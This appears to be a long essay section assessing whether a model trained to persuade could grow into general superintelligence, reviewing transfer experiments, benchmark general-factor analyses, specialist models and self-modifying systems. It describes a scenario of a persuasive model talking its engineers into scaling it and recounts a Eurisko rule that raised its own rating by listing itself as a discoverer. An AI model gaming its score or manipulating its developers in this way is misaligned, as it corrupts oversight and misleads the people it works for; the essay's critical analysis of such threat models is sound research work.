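Researchers record a base model's scores on a range of tests, train the model by reinforcement learning on problems from one domain, and then repeat the tests. Scores in the training domain show whether the training worked, and scores in other domains show whether the gains transferred. A good experiment also includes a second copy trained on a different domain, because both copies may improve for reasons unrelated to either domain's content.

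Each test can be scored in two ways. With one attempt per problem, the score measures how reliable the model is. With many attempts, say 1,024, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so the score measures how many problems the model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At *p* = 0.001, it almost always fails on a single attempt but has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

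A model that improves on single attempts, but not when given many attempts, has become more reliable at things it could already do. That can be very useful, but a model skilled at persuasion would need new abilities to become a superintelligence.

### Games that raised mathematics scores

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. The reward depended only on who won. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involved the games.

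The average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights rose 10.5 points, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Two other base models gained 8.0 and 10.1 points. Models that had already received further training gained much less. A Llama model trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained on reasoning gained 1.4. Training on the games may therefore have drawn out abilities that ordinary further training would have drawn out anyway.

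To find out what carried over from the games to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for three reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through possible cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Spotting a regularity and using it appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. Calculating expected value, which means weighting each outcome by its probability, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These rates are weak evidence that the games taught the patterns, because working through cases is ordinary mathematics and the base model had already been trained on plenty of it.

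Comparing training opponents gives better evidence. Models trained against an opponent that moved at random did not improve at reasoning. When one model trained against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than they did with self-play. So neither practice at formatting moves correctly nor winning more often was enough to produce the full gain from self-play.

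*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, tried to increase the transfer. It used the same three games but had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning in each one. A win counted in full if the model had reasoned in general terms, for example by listing cases and comparing expected payoffs, and counted for less if it had relied on rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen". The model also earned a reward when its reasoning deepened over the course of a game. Scores rose on all nine tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, including from 67.9% to 77.9% on the programming test.

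Some of the other gains are less impressive than they sound. On one 30-problem competition, the score doubled from 10% to 20%, which means the model solved six problems instead of three. When Feng and colleagues reran the original method as a comparison, the model's score on another competition fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% for the same model on the same competition. That competition has only 40 problems, so the five-point drop amounts to two problems, a difference that a single training run can easily produce.

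### The same mathematics training in two models

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) found that training on mathematics could improve other skills. Reinforcement learning improved a wider range of skills than training a model to imitate worked solutions, and it caused less forgetting.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 of the same team's mathematics problems. They tested both on four sets of mathematics problems and 14 tests outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages.

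| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
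| Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 outside tests. Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Someone who tested only one model might have concluded that training on mathematics improves planning (with Qwen) or harms it (with Gemma).

Qwen started as a base model, while Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so the difference in results may come from that earlier training and not from the model family. Gemma also learned little mathematics, gaining two to four points on three of the mathematics sets and slipping slightly on the fourth, so it had less to transfer. Even so, the effect depends on the model as well as on the training, which makes it harder to predict what persuasion training would do to a model's other skills.

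Some of the losses have mundane causes. One test asked for a single request to a tool that returns facts about axolotls. Qwen made the request correctly before the mathematics training. Afterwards it made the same request, but then invented output from the tool and repeated itself, so the grader marked it wrong. Other losses look like real errors of judgment. Given a background text that dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, the untrained model correctly rejected the statement that *First for Women* had started first, but the trained model accepted it.

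### A new mix of old strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by splitting each response into two steps. The model chooses a strategy, such as listing every case or looking for a formula, and then carries it out. Training makes it favor strategies that worked on the training problems, and the new preferences spill over to other tasks. With one training problem, the spillover is

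*P*₁(*z* | new) ∝ *P*₀(*z* | new) × [*P*₁(*z* | old) / *P*₀(*z* | old)]^*c*

Here *z* is a strategy, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities of choosing it before and after training, "old" is the training problem and "new" is the other task. The exponent *c* measures how similar the two tasks look to the model. With many training problems, the formula has one bracket for each.

Suppose a model chooses between listing cases and guessing a formula. Listing cases works on the training problem, so training raises its probability from 20% to 80%, a factor of 4, and lowers the probability of guessing a formula from 80% to 20%, a factor of 1/4. On a new task, the model was equally likely to choose either method before training. If *c* is 0.5, the factors for this task are the square roots, 2 and 1/2, and after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the model lists cases 80% of the time. It then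 succeeds more often if the new task requires listing cases and less often if it requires a formula. If *c* is 0, training doesn't change how the model approaches the new task.

This would explain why two models respond differently to the same problems, since they start with different preferences and represent different tasks as similar. The formula multiplies the probability each strategy already had, so a strategy with no chance of being used on the new task before training still has none afterward. However, the proof assumes a fixed library of strategies and a fixed way of representing problems, and real training may change both.

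The scores over many attempts fit this account fairly well. On one year's competition problems, Qwen's single-attempt score rose from 16% to 33%, while the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. It became more reliable overall but lost a few problems that it used to solve occasionally. On the next year's competition, both scores rose. But in each year, the change in the many-attempt score comes from two questions out of 30, and most of those questions counted as solved because of only one to three correct answers.

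A task about moving boxes gave larger differences. After training, Qwen solved 51 of 100 problems at least once, up from 34, and Gemma solved 30, up from 16. Gemma failed one of the newly solved problems in all 1,024 attempts before training, then solved it in 749 of 1,024 attempts afterwards. Gemma didn't necessarily learn a new strategy. A model can fail 1,024 times and still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and training can make a rare success much more frequent.

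Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen's strategies before and after training, collecting 16 responses at each stage to each of 240 questions and using language models to group them by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's programs used a much faster search.

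That 12.7% is the best evidence in the study for something new, but 16 responses are a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 from the base model would also contain strategies missing from the first, so only the part of the 12.7% above that rate could count as new.

Reweighting can greatly improve a model in the domain where it trains, because each small change earns a reward that guides the next one. A defender of the claim could cite AlphaZero, whose networks began by playing almost at random. Every move of its later, superhuman games was possible from the start, and training found those games by making good moves slightly more likely, millions of times over. On an untrained task, however, nothing corrects the model when its new preferences are wrong, which is how Gemma could get better at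 using software tools and worse at planning. Training could likewise keep refining a persuader's persuasion, but its chemistry would change only through side effects of that training.

### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

If domains shared most of their skills, training on any one of them should help all the others by similar amounts. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one small Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. In every logic problem, some speakers always lie, others always tell the truth, and the solver has to work out which are which. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

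| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Mathematics scores improved a great deal whatever the model practiced, while logic and puzzle scores did so only with practice on logic and puzzles. The researchers suggest that the base model's training data had included a lot of mathematics and little of the other two, so almost any further training could bring out the mathematics it had already learned. The first column supports this. Problems about liars raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as mathematics problems did, though they probably didn't teach that much mathematics.

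The order of training also mattered. A copy trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but after further training on mathematics it scored only 25.4%, about the same as guessing on a four-option test. Training on mathematics and then science gave 40.8%. A system that goes through many rebuilds, each aimed at a different skill, could lose earlier gains in this way. Mixing the domains in training partly prevents this, and it gave the best results in some combinations.

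Two other studies disagree about how well training on mathematics transfers to other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six domains and found mathematics among the least useful to the others. Training on tables raised scores on a test of simulating processes by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found the opposite using a more cautious measure, the level of accuracy that could be mathematically guaranteed. By that measure, training on mathematics helped every other domain in the study, while training on database queries made mathematics slightly worse. The studies used different tests and training problems, which may fully explain the disagreement. But if researchers still can't agree on whether mathematics transfers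 well after years of work on it, there is no basis for a confident answer about persuasion.

### Errors that look like transfer

The easiest mistake is to credit the training with an ability the model gained in pretraining. If persuasion training makes a model better at programming, the reason may be that the base model had already learned from millions of programs and the new training only led it to use that knowledge. The improvement would be real and useful, but further persuasion training would stop adding to it once the model was using everything it had learned in pretraining.

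Training can also raise a model's scores in other domains just by teaching it the answer format. Most tests require the answer in a particular form, and a base model often solves a problem but states the answer in a way the grading program can't read. Yang and colleagues' model started at 8% to 11% on the science test, where random guessing gives 25%. Not knowing science could hardly explain a score that far below chance, so much of the later improvement probably came from learning the expected format.

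The games are a clearer case. Before training, the small Qwen model won 0.2% of its matches against a Gemini model at Pig Dice, a dice game it never practiced. After training on noughts and crosses alone, it won 97.6%. Noughts and crosses teaches nothing about dice, so the most likely explanation is that the untrained model was not stating its moves properly.

Differences in grading can be larger than the effects researchers are trying to measure. Four of these studies tested the same Qwen model, with 4 billion weights, on the same 500 mathematics problems before training it. It scored about 40% in one study, and 65.8%, 71.6% and 73.4% in the others. A study that starts from 40% can therefore report a large gain even if the model learned little mathematics.

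Researchers can check for this by reading the wrong answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Where and What to Reward?* for the study in which accuracy started at 71.6%. Of the base model's responses, 1.8% had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, and 26.6% had errors in the reasoning. After training on mathematics, those figures fell to 0.6% and 19.6%, so most of the improvement in that experiment was in the reasoning.

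Average scores can hide forgetting. Across the 14 outside tests in Cheng and colleagues' study, Gemma's average rose by 0.9 points even though its score fell on ten of them. A 26-point gain on a reading-comprehension test offset most of the losses, and smaller gains on three other tests offset the rest. Qwen's average rose by 3.4 points, but by only 0.5 without the reading-comprehension test. Judged by the averages alone, both models would seem to have become slightly more general.

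Forgetting can also go unnoticed because nobody tests for it. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to disprove false mathematical statements with counterexamples. Training it to imitate good answers raised its success rate from 30% to 35%, and every answer now had the correct form. But its ability to recognize true theorems fell from 27% to zero, because it had learned to produce a counterexample to everything.

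Reinforcement learning repaired the damage, though how well depended on the reward. One version of the model received partial credit for incomplete answers, and another received credit only for complete ones. After training, each found valid counterexamples half the time, but the first recognized 34% of true theorems and the second 65%. Their scores in the training domain did not reflect this difference.

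### Training for approval, negotiation and persuasion

There is little direct evidence on how persuasion training affects other skills. The closest large experiment trained models to write answers people would like, which resembles persuasion in that the reward depends on an audience's reaction rather than a check of the facts.

Yin and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 5,000 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored the replies without seeing any correct answers. The Qwen model's score rose from 71.6% to 79.2% on the 500 mathematics problems, and a copy trained on mathematics reached 79.8%. On a programming test, the Qwen model rose from 58.5% to 82.3%, again close to the math-trained copy's score. Training on mathematics was clearly better only for the hardest competition problems.

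So training for approval can improve mathematics and programming, which is the most encouraging result for the claim in this group of experiments. But the model that scored highest for open-ended conversation was no better at mathematics than the one that scored lowest. Across the eight combinations of training problems and rewards that the researchers compared, conversation scores ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%, while scores on the 500 mathematics problems stayed between 77.6% and 81.0%.

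More training had the same effect. Conversation kept improving as the researchers added more requests, but the gains in mathematics and programming were mostly complete after the first 1,000. In Chalmers's terms, *G* kept rising after *H* had mostly stopped. This doesn't refute the claim, because *H* can level off for a while and still loosely track *G*, but a defender needs a reason to expect *H* to start rising again.

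Approval also differs from persuasion as a training reward. The researchers suggest that a model of human preferences, trained on many comparisons between better and worse answers, may reward correctness and good reasoning to some extent. A persuader's reward, as in the bridge example, is the same whether or not its claims are true.

The negotiation game comes closer to persuasion, since one player has to get another to agree. Feng and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each of the three games. The table gives each copy's results on mathematics and programming and its average over all nine tests.

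| Trained on | Mathematics (500 problems) | Programming | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 65.8 | 67.9 | 36.9 |
| Noughts and crosses | 76.4 | 78.5 | 44.9 |
| Three-card poker | 76.6 | 77.3 | 45.9 |
| Negotiation | 73.6 | 78.2 | 44.6 |

The copy trained on negotiation improved on eight of the nine tests and stayed level on the other. The copy trained on noughts and crosses, which involves no social skill, did just as well, so the negotiation result isn't good evidence that a social skill can spread to programming. All three copies probably gained from something the games have in common, such as practice at reasoning step by step before making a move. GPT-4 also rewarded abstract reasoning during this training, so the copies weren't trained only to win.

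The same thing happened in the earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues on an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other. The untrained model won 49.6% of its games against a Gemini model. The copy trained on negotiation won 82.8% and the copy trained on noughts and crosses won 79.9%, a difference of only about three percentage points even in a game of deception.

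Two studies trained models to persuade. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model that negotiates prices with customers. Its persuasion scores rose by about 30% during training, and the improvement carried over to real conversations. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights to change the opinions of a larger one. The smaller model became significantly more persuasive, though still less so than leading general models. These results show that training can make a small model more persuasive, but they don't show whether it improves other skills.

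A small project could answer that question. Researchers could train one copy of a base model to persuade people and another to play noughts and crosses, and give both the same practice at formatting answers. They would test each copy on chemistry, programming and AI research at several points during training, publish every score separately, and count the problems each copy solves when given many attempts as well as when given one. If the claim is right, the copy trained on persuasion will come to score higher on those tests than the other copy, and its lead will keep growing as long as its persuasion improves.

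## Reading general ability from scaling and benchmark scores

Transfer experiments compare one model before and after training, but far more evidence about generality comes from comparing different finished models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and developers have improved performance on a great many tasks at once by making models larger. This is weaker support for the claim than it first appears, because skills can rise together when something else, such as model size, raises them all. A system that excels at persuasion would need that one skill to raise the rest.

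### What happened as models grew

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the finding behind much of the investment in AI during the 2020s. When developers increase a model's size, training text and computing power together in the right proportions, its error in predicting text falls smoothly, following a power law. Roughly, each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same fraction, so if the first cuts it by 15%, the next does too.

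Better prediction of Internet text is some evidence of general ability because the text ranges from recipes and proofs to court judgments and computer programs. A model that predicts all of these better has to capture some of what their writers knew. As models grew, they improved at translating, summarizing and answering questions without being trained for each task separately.

Model size matters much more for some tasks than for others. Kearns compared models on 19 difficult reasoning tasks. Size accounted for 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous misspellings of famous names, but only 12% on one about working out who is telling the truth.

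Comparisons like these mix models that differ in many ways, but one experiment compared four sizes of the same model, Google's PaLM 2, from 3.9 to 16.1 billion weights. Performance on 27 tests improved with size, though faster on some tests than on others (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

So there is good evidence that scaling broadens a model's abilities. However, the developers improved both arithmetic and translation by changing something that both skills depend on, not by using one skill to improve the other. A persuasive model might well become broader if it talked its engineers into training a larger base model on more varied text, but so would any other model they scaled up in the same way.

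### The general factor and how to compute it

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. Psychologists still argue about the cause, but they can measure the pattern without settling that argument. AI researchers have applied the same method to models' test scores.

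In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescales every column to have the same average and spread. He then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. He treats this sum, the first principal component, as the general factor and measures its strength by its share of all the variation in the table.

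For *K* tests in which every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is

[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*

Four tests correlated at 0.9 give a share of 92.5%. Four unrelated tests still give 25%, so the share is above zero even when there is no general factor. Human test results typically give 40% to 60%.

The share measures how consistently the tests rank the models, not how good the models are. A group of models could all do poorly on every test and still have a share of 95% if the slightly better ones were better on every test.

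### Is the factor getting stronger or weaker?

Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar analysis of 156 models on 10 tests, in which the general factor accounted for 75%.

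The whole difference between those two figures could come from the studies' different methods, so it may not be evidence that AI has become more general. Ilić and Gignac's calculation also included a smaller factor for reading and knowledge, which accounted for some of the variation. Their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so the first principal component of their data would account for about 75% or more of the variation.

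Krakauer reports that the share fell over time. He grouped models by release date and calculated the share for each period from tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
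| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The share fell from 92% to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories beginning to specialize, after all following the same recipe of larger models and more data. If he is right, general ability described these systems less accurately just as they became much more capable.

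But the last period in his data has only four models, too few for a significance test. He tested the other large groups by shuffling the scores within each column, which removes any real connection between the tests. With seven models, shuffled scores gave a share of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often, so 64% is compatible with either no general factor or a strong one. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, though it compares only eight models with seven.

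The factor still appears in a larger and more recent set of scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 entries, some of them the same model at different effort settings, and 12 tests, four of which imitate professional or agentic work. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Models' average scores on the other tests explained 77% of the variation in their scores on the work-related ones.

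### Why scores can rise together without raising each other

Here is an invented example with six models of three sizes, scored out of 100.

| Model | Size (billions of weights) | Persuasion | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 22 | 18 |
| B | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| C | 10 | 42 | 38 |
| D | 10 | 38 | 42 |
| E | 100 | 62 | 58 |
| F | 100 | 58 | 62 |

The correlation between persuasion and chemistry is 0.97, and the general factor accounts for more than 98% of the variation. But the correlation comes entirely from differences in model size. Between any two models of the same size, the more persuasive one is worse at chemistry. If developers trained model B for persuasion until it scored 58, the table would give them no reason to expect its chemistry score to match model F's 62.

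Release date can have the same effect, since newer models tend to be trained with more data, better methods and more computing power. The training data can too, if a developer adds persuasive essays and chemistry textbooks at the same time.

Researchers can check how much of the real pattern comes from causes like these by removing the effect of size or date from each score and recalculating the correlations. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five tests, and the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the variation the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no reduction.

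Unlike the invented models, real models have skills that remain positively correlated after the adjustment. This is some evidence for a shared ability, and if the correlations had vanished, that would have counted against the idea of a core underlying every skill. But the adjustment removes only what the researchers could measure. Two models of the same size and age may still differ in the quality of their data, the amount of later training or their developer's budget, and any of these could raise many scores together. Developers also try to improve on all the popular tests, which could have the same effect.

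The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. On raw scores, Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. After he rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for leveling off near the maximum, three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Zhu tried a related rescaling and found that the first factor became stronger instead. It would be unwise to treat any of these percentages as a measure of how unified AI abilities are.

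Chalmers's tracking relation requires more than a correlation. In the invented table, strict tracking fails because model A is better than B at persuasion and worse at chemistry. The table fits loose tracking better, since every model that scores above 50 for persuasion scores at least 58 for chemistry, but developers produced those scores by making larger models. Tracking has to hold among the persuader's own descendants, which would be distinguished by greater skill at persuasion. If they also had larger base models and broader data, their chemistry might improve, but the table would then be evidence that size was the cause. Public leaderboards mostly contain general models and few, if any, that developers have pushed to an extreme in persuasion alone, so even a perfect correlation there can't show what would happen to such specialized models.

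### General models against specialists

If every skill were separate, a specialist should have a lasting advantage, because all its training can go into one subject. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist with a later general model.

The specialist, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's general model o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It received extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and used a selection procedure that people had designed for the contest. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit.

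o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human competitors. The later general model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, without the elaborate procedure. o3 had also learned to do some of the checking itself. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's answers with those of a faster one.

The ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show how much the specialization had helped.

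| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi with extra programming training | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi with extra training and the full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| o3 (general) | 2,724 |

This is good evidence that a general model can overtake a specialist, but the comparison was uneven because the general model was newer and had more reinforcement learning. Specialization clearly helped o1, whose rating rose by 541 points when it was prepared for contests, but OpenAI did not report how much the same specialization would have added to the newer model.

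Later contest systems still used it. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by adding a method that generates many programs, groups them and ranks them. For the 2026 contest, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and procedure built specifically for the competition.

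Results in biology are similar. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology research, had the highest score among available models on a bioinformatics test. On a second set of eleven biology tasks, it beat the general GPT-5.4 on six. Specialization still helps, but it gave no overwhelming advantage on the second set.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, which is normally work for specialized biology models. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences that would fold into those shapes and chose which candidates to test.

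In OpenAI's test, 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) attached to their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19%, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. One target accounted for 18 of OpenAI's 35 successes and another for one, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

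In computer tests, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time at designing a protein around a fixed fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that task, but it beat a specialized program by 93% to 50% at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. The general models were weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. So a general model can now match or beat specialized programs at parts of their work, but it still relies on them for other parts.

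### Strong and weak in the same model

A high average score can hide a serious weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) compared new models on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. That one score could matter more than the overall lead for a system that has to improve its own code.

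Performance on scientific images is uneven in a different way. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on questions about the evidence in such images, with three attempts at each of 161 tasks. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64% and was right on all three attempts for 103 tasks, but it led in only three of the eight subject areas.

A model can do much worse on a task when the same information is presented in a different form. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on a task of searching boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 with both the picture and a text description. The 11 people who took the test showed no significant difference between text and pictures. Most of the models were from 2025, and newer ones may handle pictures better.

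This is the same study that found a general factor accounting for 75% of the variation. The two findings are compatible because the study's 10 standard tests included none based on pictures. In a much smaller sample of models, scores on visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on standard tests. A set of tests that leaves out a model's weakest areas will make its abilities look more unified than they are.

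Some of the unevenness in models' skills is systematic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability number predicts most test scores well. But it also cites an analysis that found a second component, which distinguishes models that are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Many of Anthropic's Claude models had this profile. Training choices can evidently raise one of a model's skills well above what its general score would predict.

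### From breadth to peaks

In the programming and protein examples, developers built a broad model first, and exceptional skill in particular domains came later. The contest specialist o1-ioi began as the general o1. The systems that out-argued champion debaters were also general models. Even if the general factor reflects a shared ability that raises every score, persuasive skill is one result of that ability, and training a model to persuade would not necessarily strengthen the ability itself.

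Systems such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero's Go network also became extraordinarily good at one game without gaining general ability. But they weren't built on a broad base model, so they are imperfect precedents for a modern AI that excels at persuasion.

A defender's best example is probably the reasoning models. OpenAI reports that o3 did better than o1 in programming contests and also solved 22.8 percentage points more of a set of real software problems. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve more than contest performance. But o3 was also trained with much more computing power, the improvement was still in programming, and the model had learned from a broad range of text before the reinforcement learning began.

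The record of scaling and benchmark scores mostly shows broad ability leading to exceptional skill in particular areas. The claim needs evidence of the reverse, and the record contains no clear example of a system that became exceptional at one thing and whose other abilities then grew because of that skill.

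## Testing self-modification in working systems

Programs that change their own design have existed since the early 1980s, and since 2025 several agents built on language models have done so with measurable gains. If one skill can grow into others through self-modification, these systems should show some sign of it. Most reports give a score from before the changes and a higher one from after, but ordinary tuning could produce the same result. Four checks help distinguish the growth of new skills from tuning.

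1. Inheritance: does the changed version carry out the next round of changes? If the original system does all the editing, it has made a better product without getting better at making one.
2. The next round: does each round gain as much as the one before? A large total can come almost entirely from the first few rounds.
3. Other domains: do scores rise on kinds of task that played no part in choosing which changes to keep? New problems of the same kind only rule out memorized answers.
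4. Cost: how much computing, money and human work did the gain take, counting the failed versions and the testing?

### Eurisko and the program before it

In the mid-1970s, before Eurisko, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb for altering concepts and judging the results. From these it reached the natural numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that it found little of interest.

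*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, explains both the success and the stall. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new ones by altering those programs slightly. Much of its apparent talent came from the fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics, because a small change to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. For example, one program tested whether two lists were identical by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. Removing the comparison of items left a program that tested only whether the lists were equally long, which is close to the idea of number. But as AM's concepts became more advanced, their programs grew longer, and a small change to a long program usually produces nonsense.

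AM's rules of thumb were long programs too, so altering them in the same way rarely worked. For Eurisko, Lenat split each rule into many small labeled parts, so that changing one part often produced a usable new rule. Rules could then modify other rules, or themselves. Eurisko's best-known success was designing fleets of spaceships for a tournament, which Lenat won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the tournament's rules. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

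Eurisko passes the inheritance check because new rules joined the collection and could act on the rest. It worked in several domains, including chip design, but Lenat had to supply the starting concepts for each. He also spent a good deal of time reviewing the results between runs and removing rules he thought worthless. One rule had earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable ideas. Any system that selects changes by score can favor changes that raise the score without improving the system. Eurisko did not keep improving, and Lenat spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer largely by hand.

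### Proof and testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, would not need anyone to weed out bad changes. It starts with a program for its ordinary task, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms about its hardware, code, environment and goal. The machine rewrites its code, which may include the proof searcher, when it finds a proof that the change will serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. If the axioms are true, each rewrite is therefore better in expectation than waiting for another. However, it is hard to write axioms strong enough to prove anything useful about a complicated world. A system built for persuasion would need axioms about how people respond to arguments, and nobody has those. Even with good axioms, some beneficial rewrites may have no proof.

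Recent systems rely on test scores instead of proofs. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a simple loop:

1. The current agent attempts a fixed set of programming tasks, and the system records its scores, cost and speed.
2. The system picks the best agent so far. Task scores count for half, and low cost and high speed for a quarter each.
3. That agent reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes it into the agent's code.
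4. The new version attempts the tasks, and the loop repeats.

The agent edited only its scaffold, not the weights of the language models inside it (mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet). For instance, it could at first change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote itself a tool for replacing selected parts.

On 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53% in the 14th round and was 51% in the 15th and last. The run cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, with a fall from 44% to 27% in round 13. The best score so far rose by 21 percentage points in the first four rounds, nine in the next five and six in the last six. The gains also shrink when measured in odds, from a factor of 3 to about 1.4 and then 1.3. These results point to diminishing returns, but they are weak evidence about compounding because they come from a single run on few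 tasks, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

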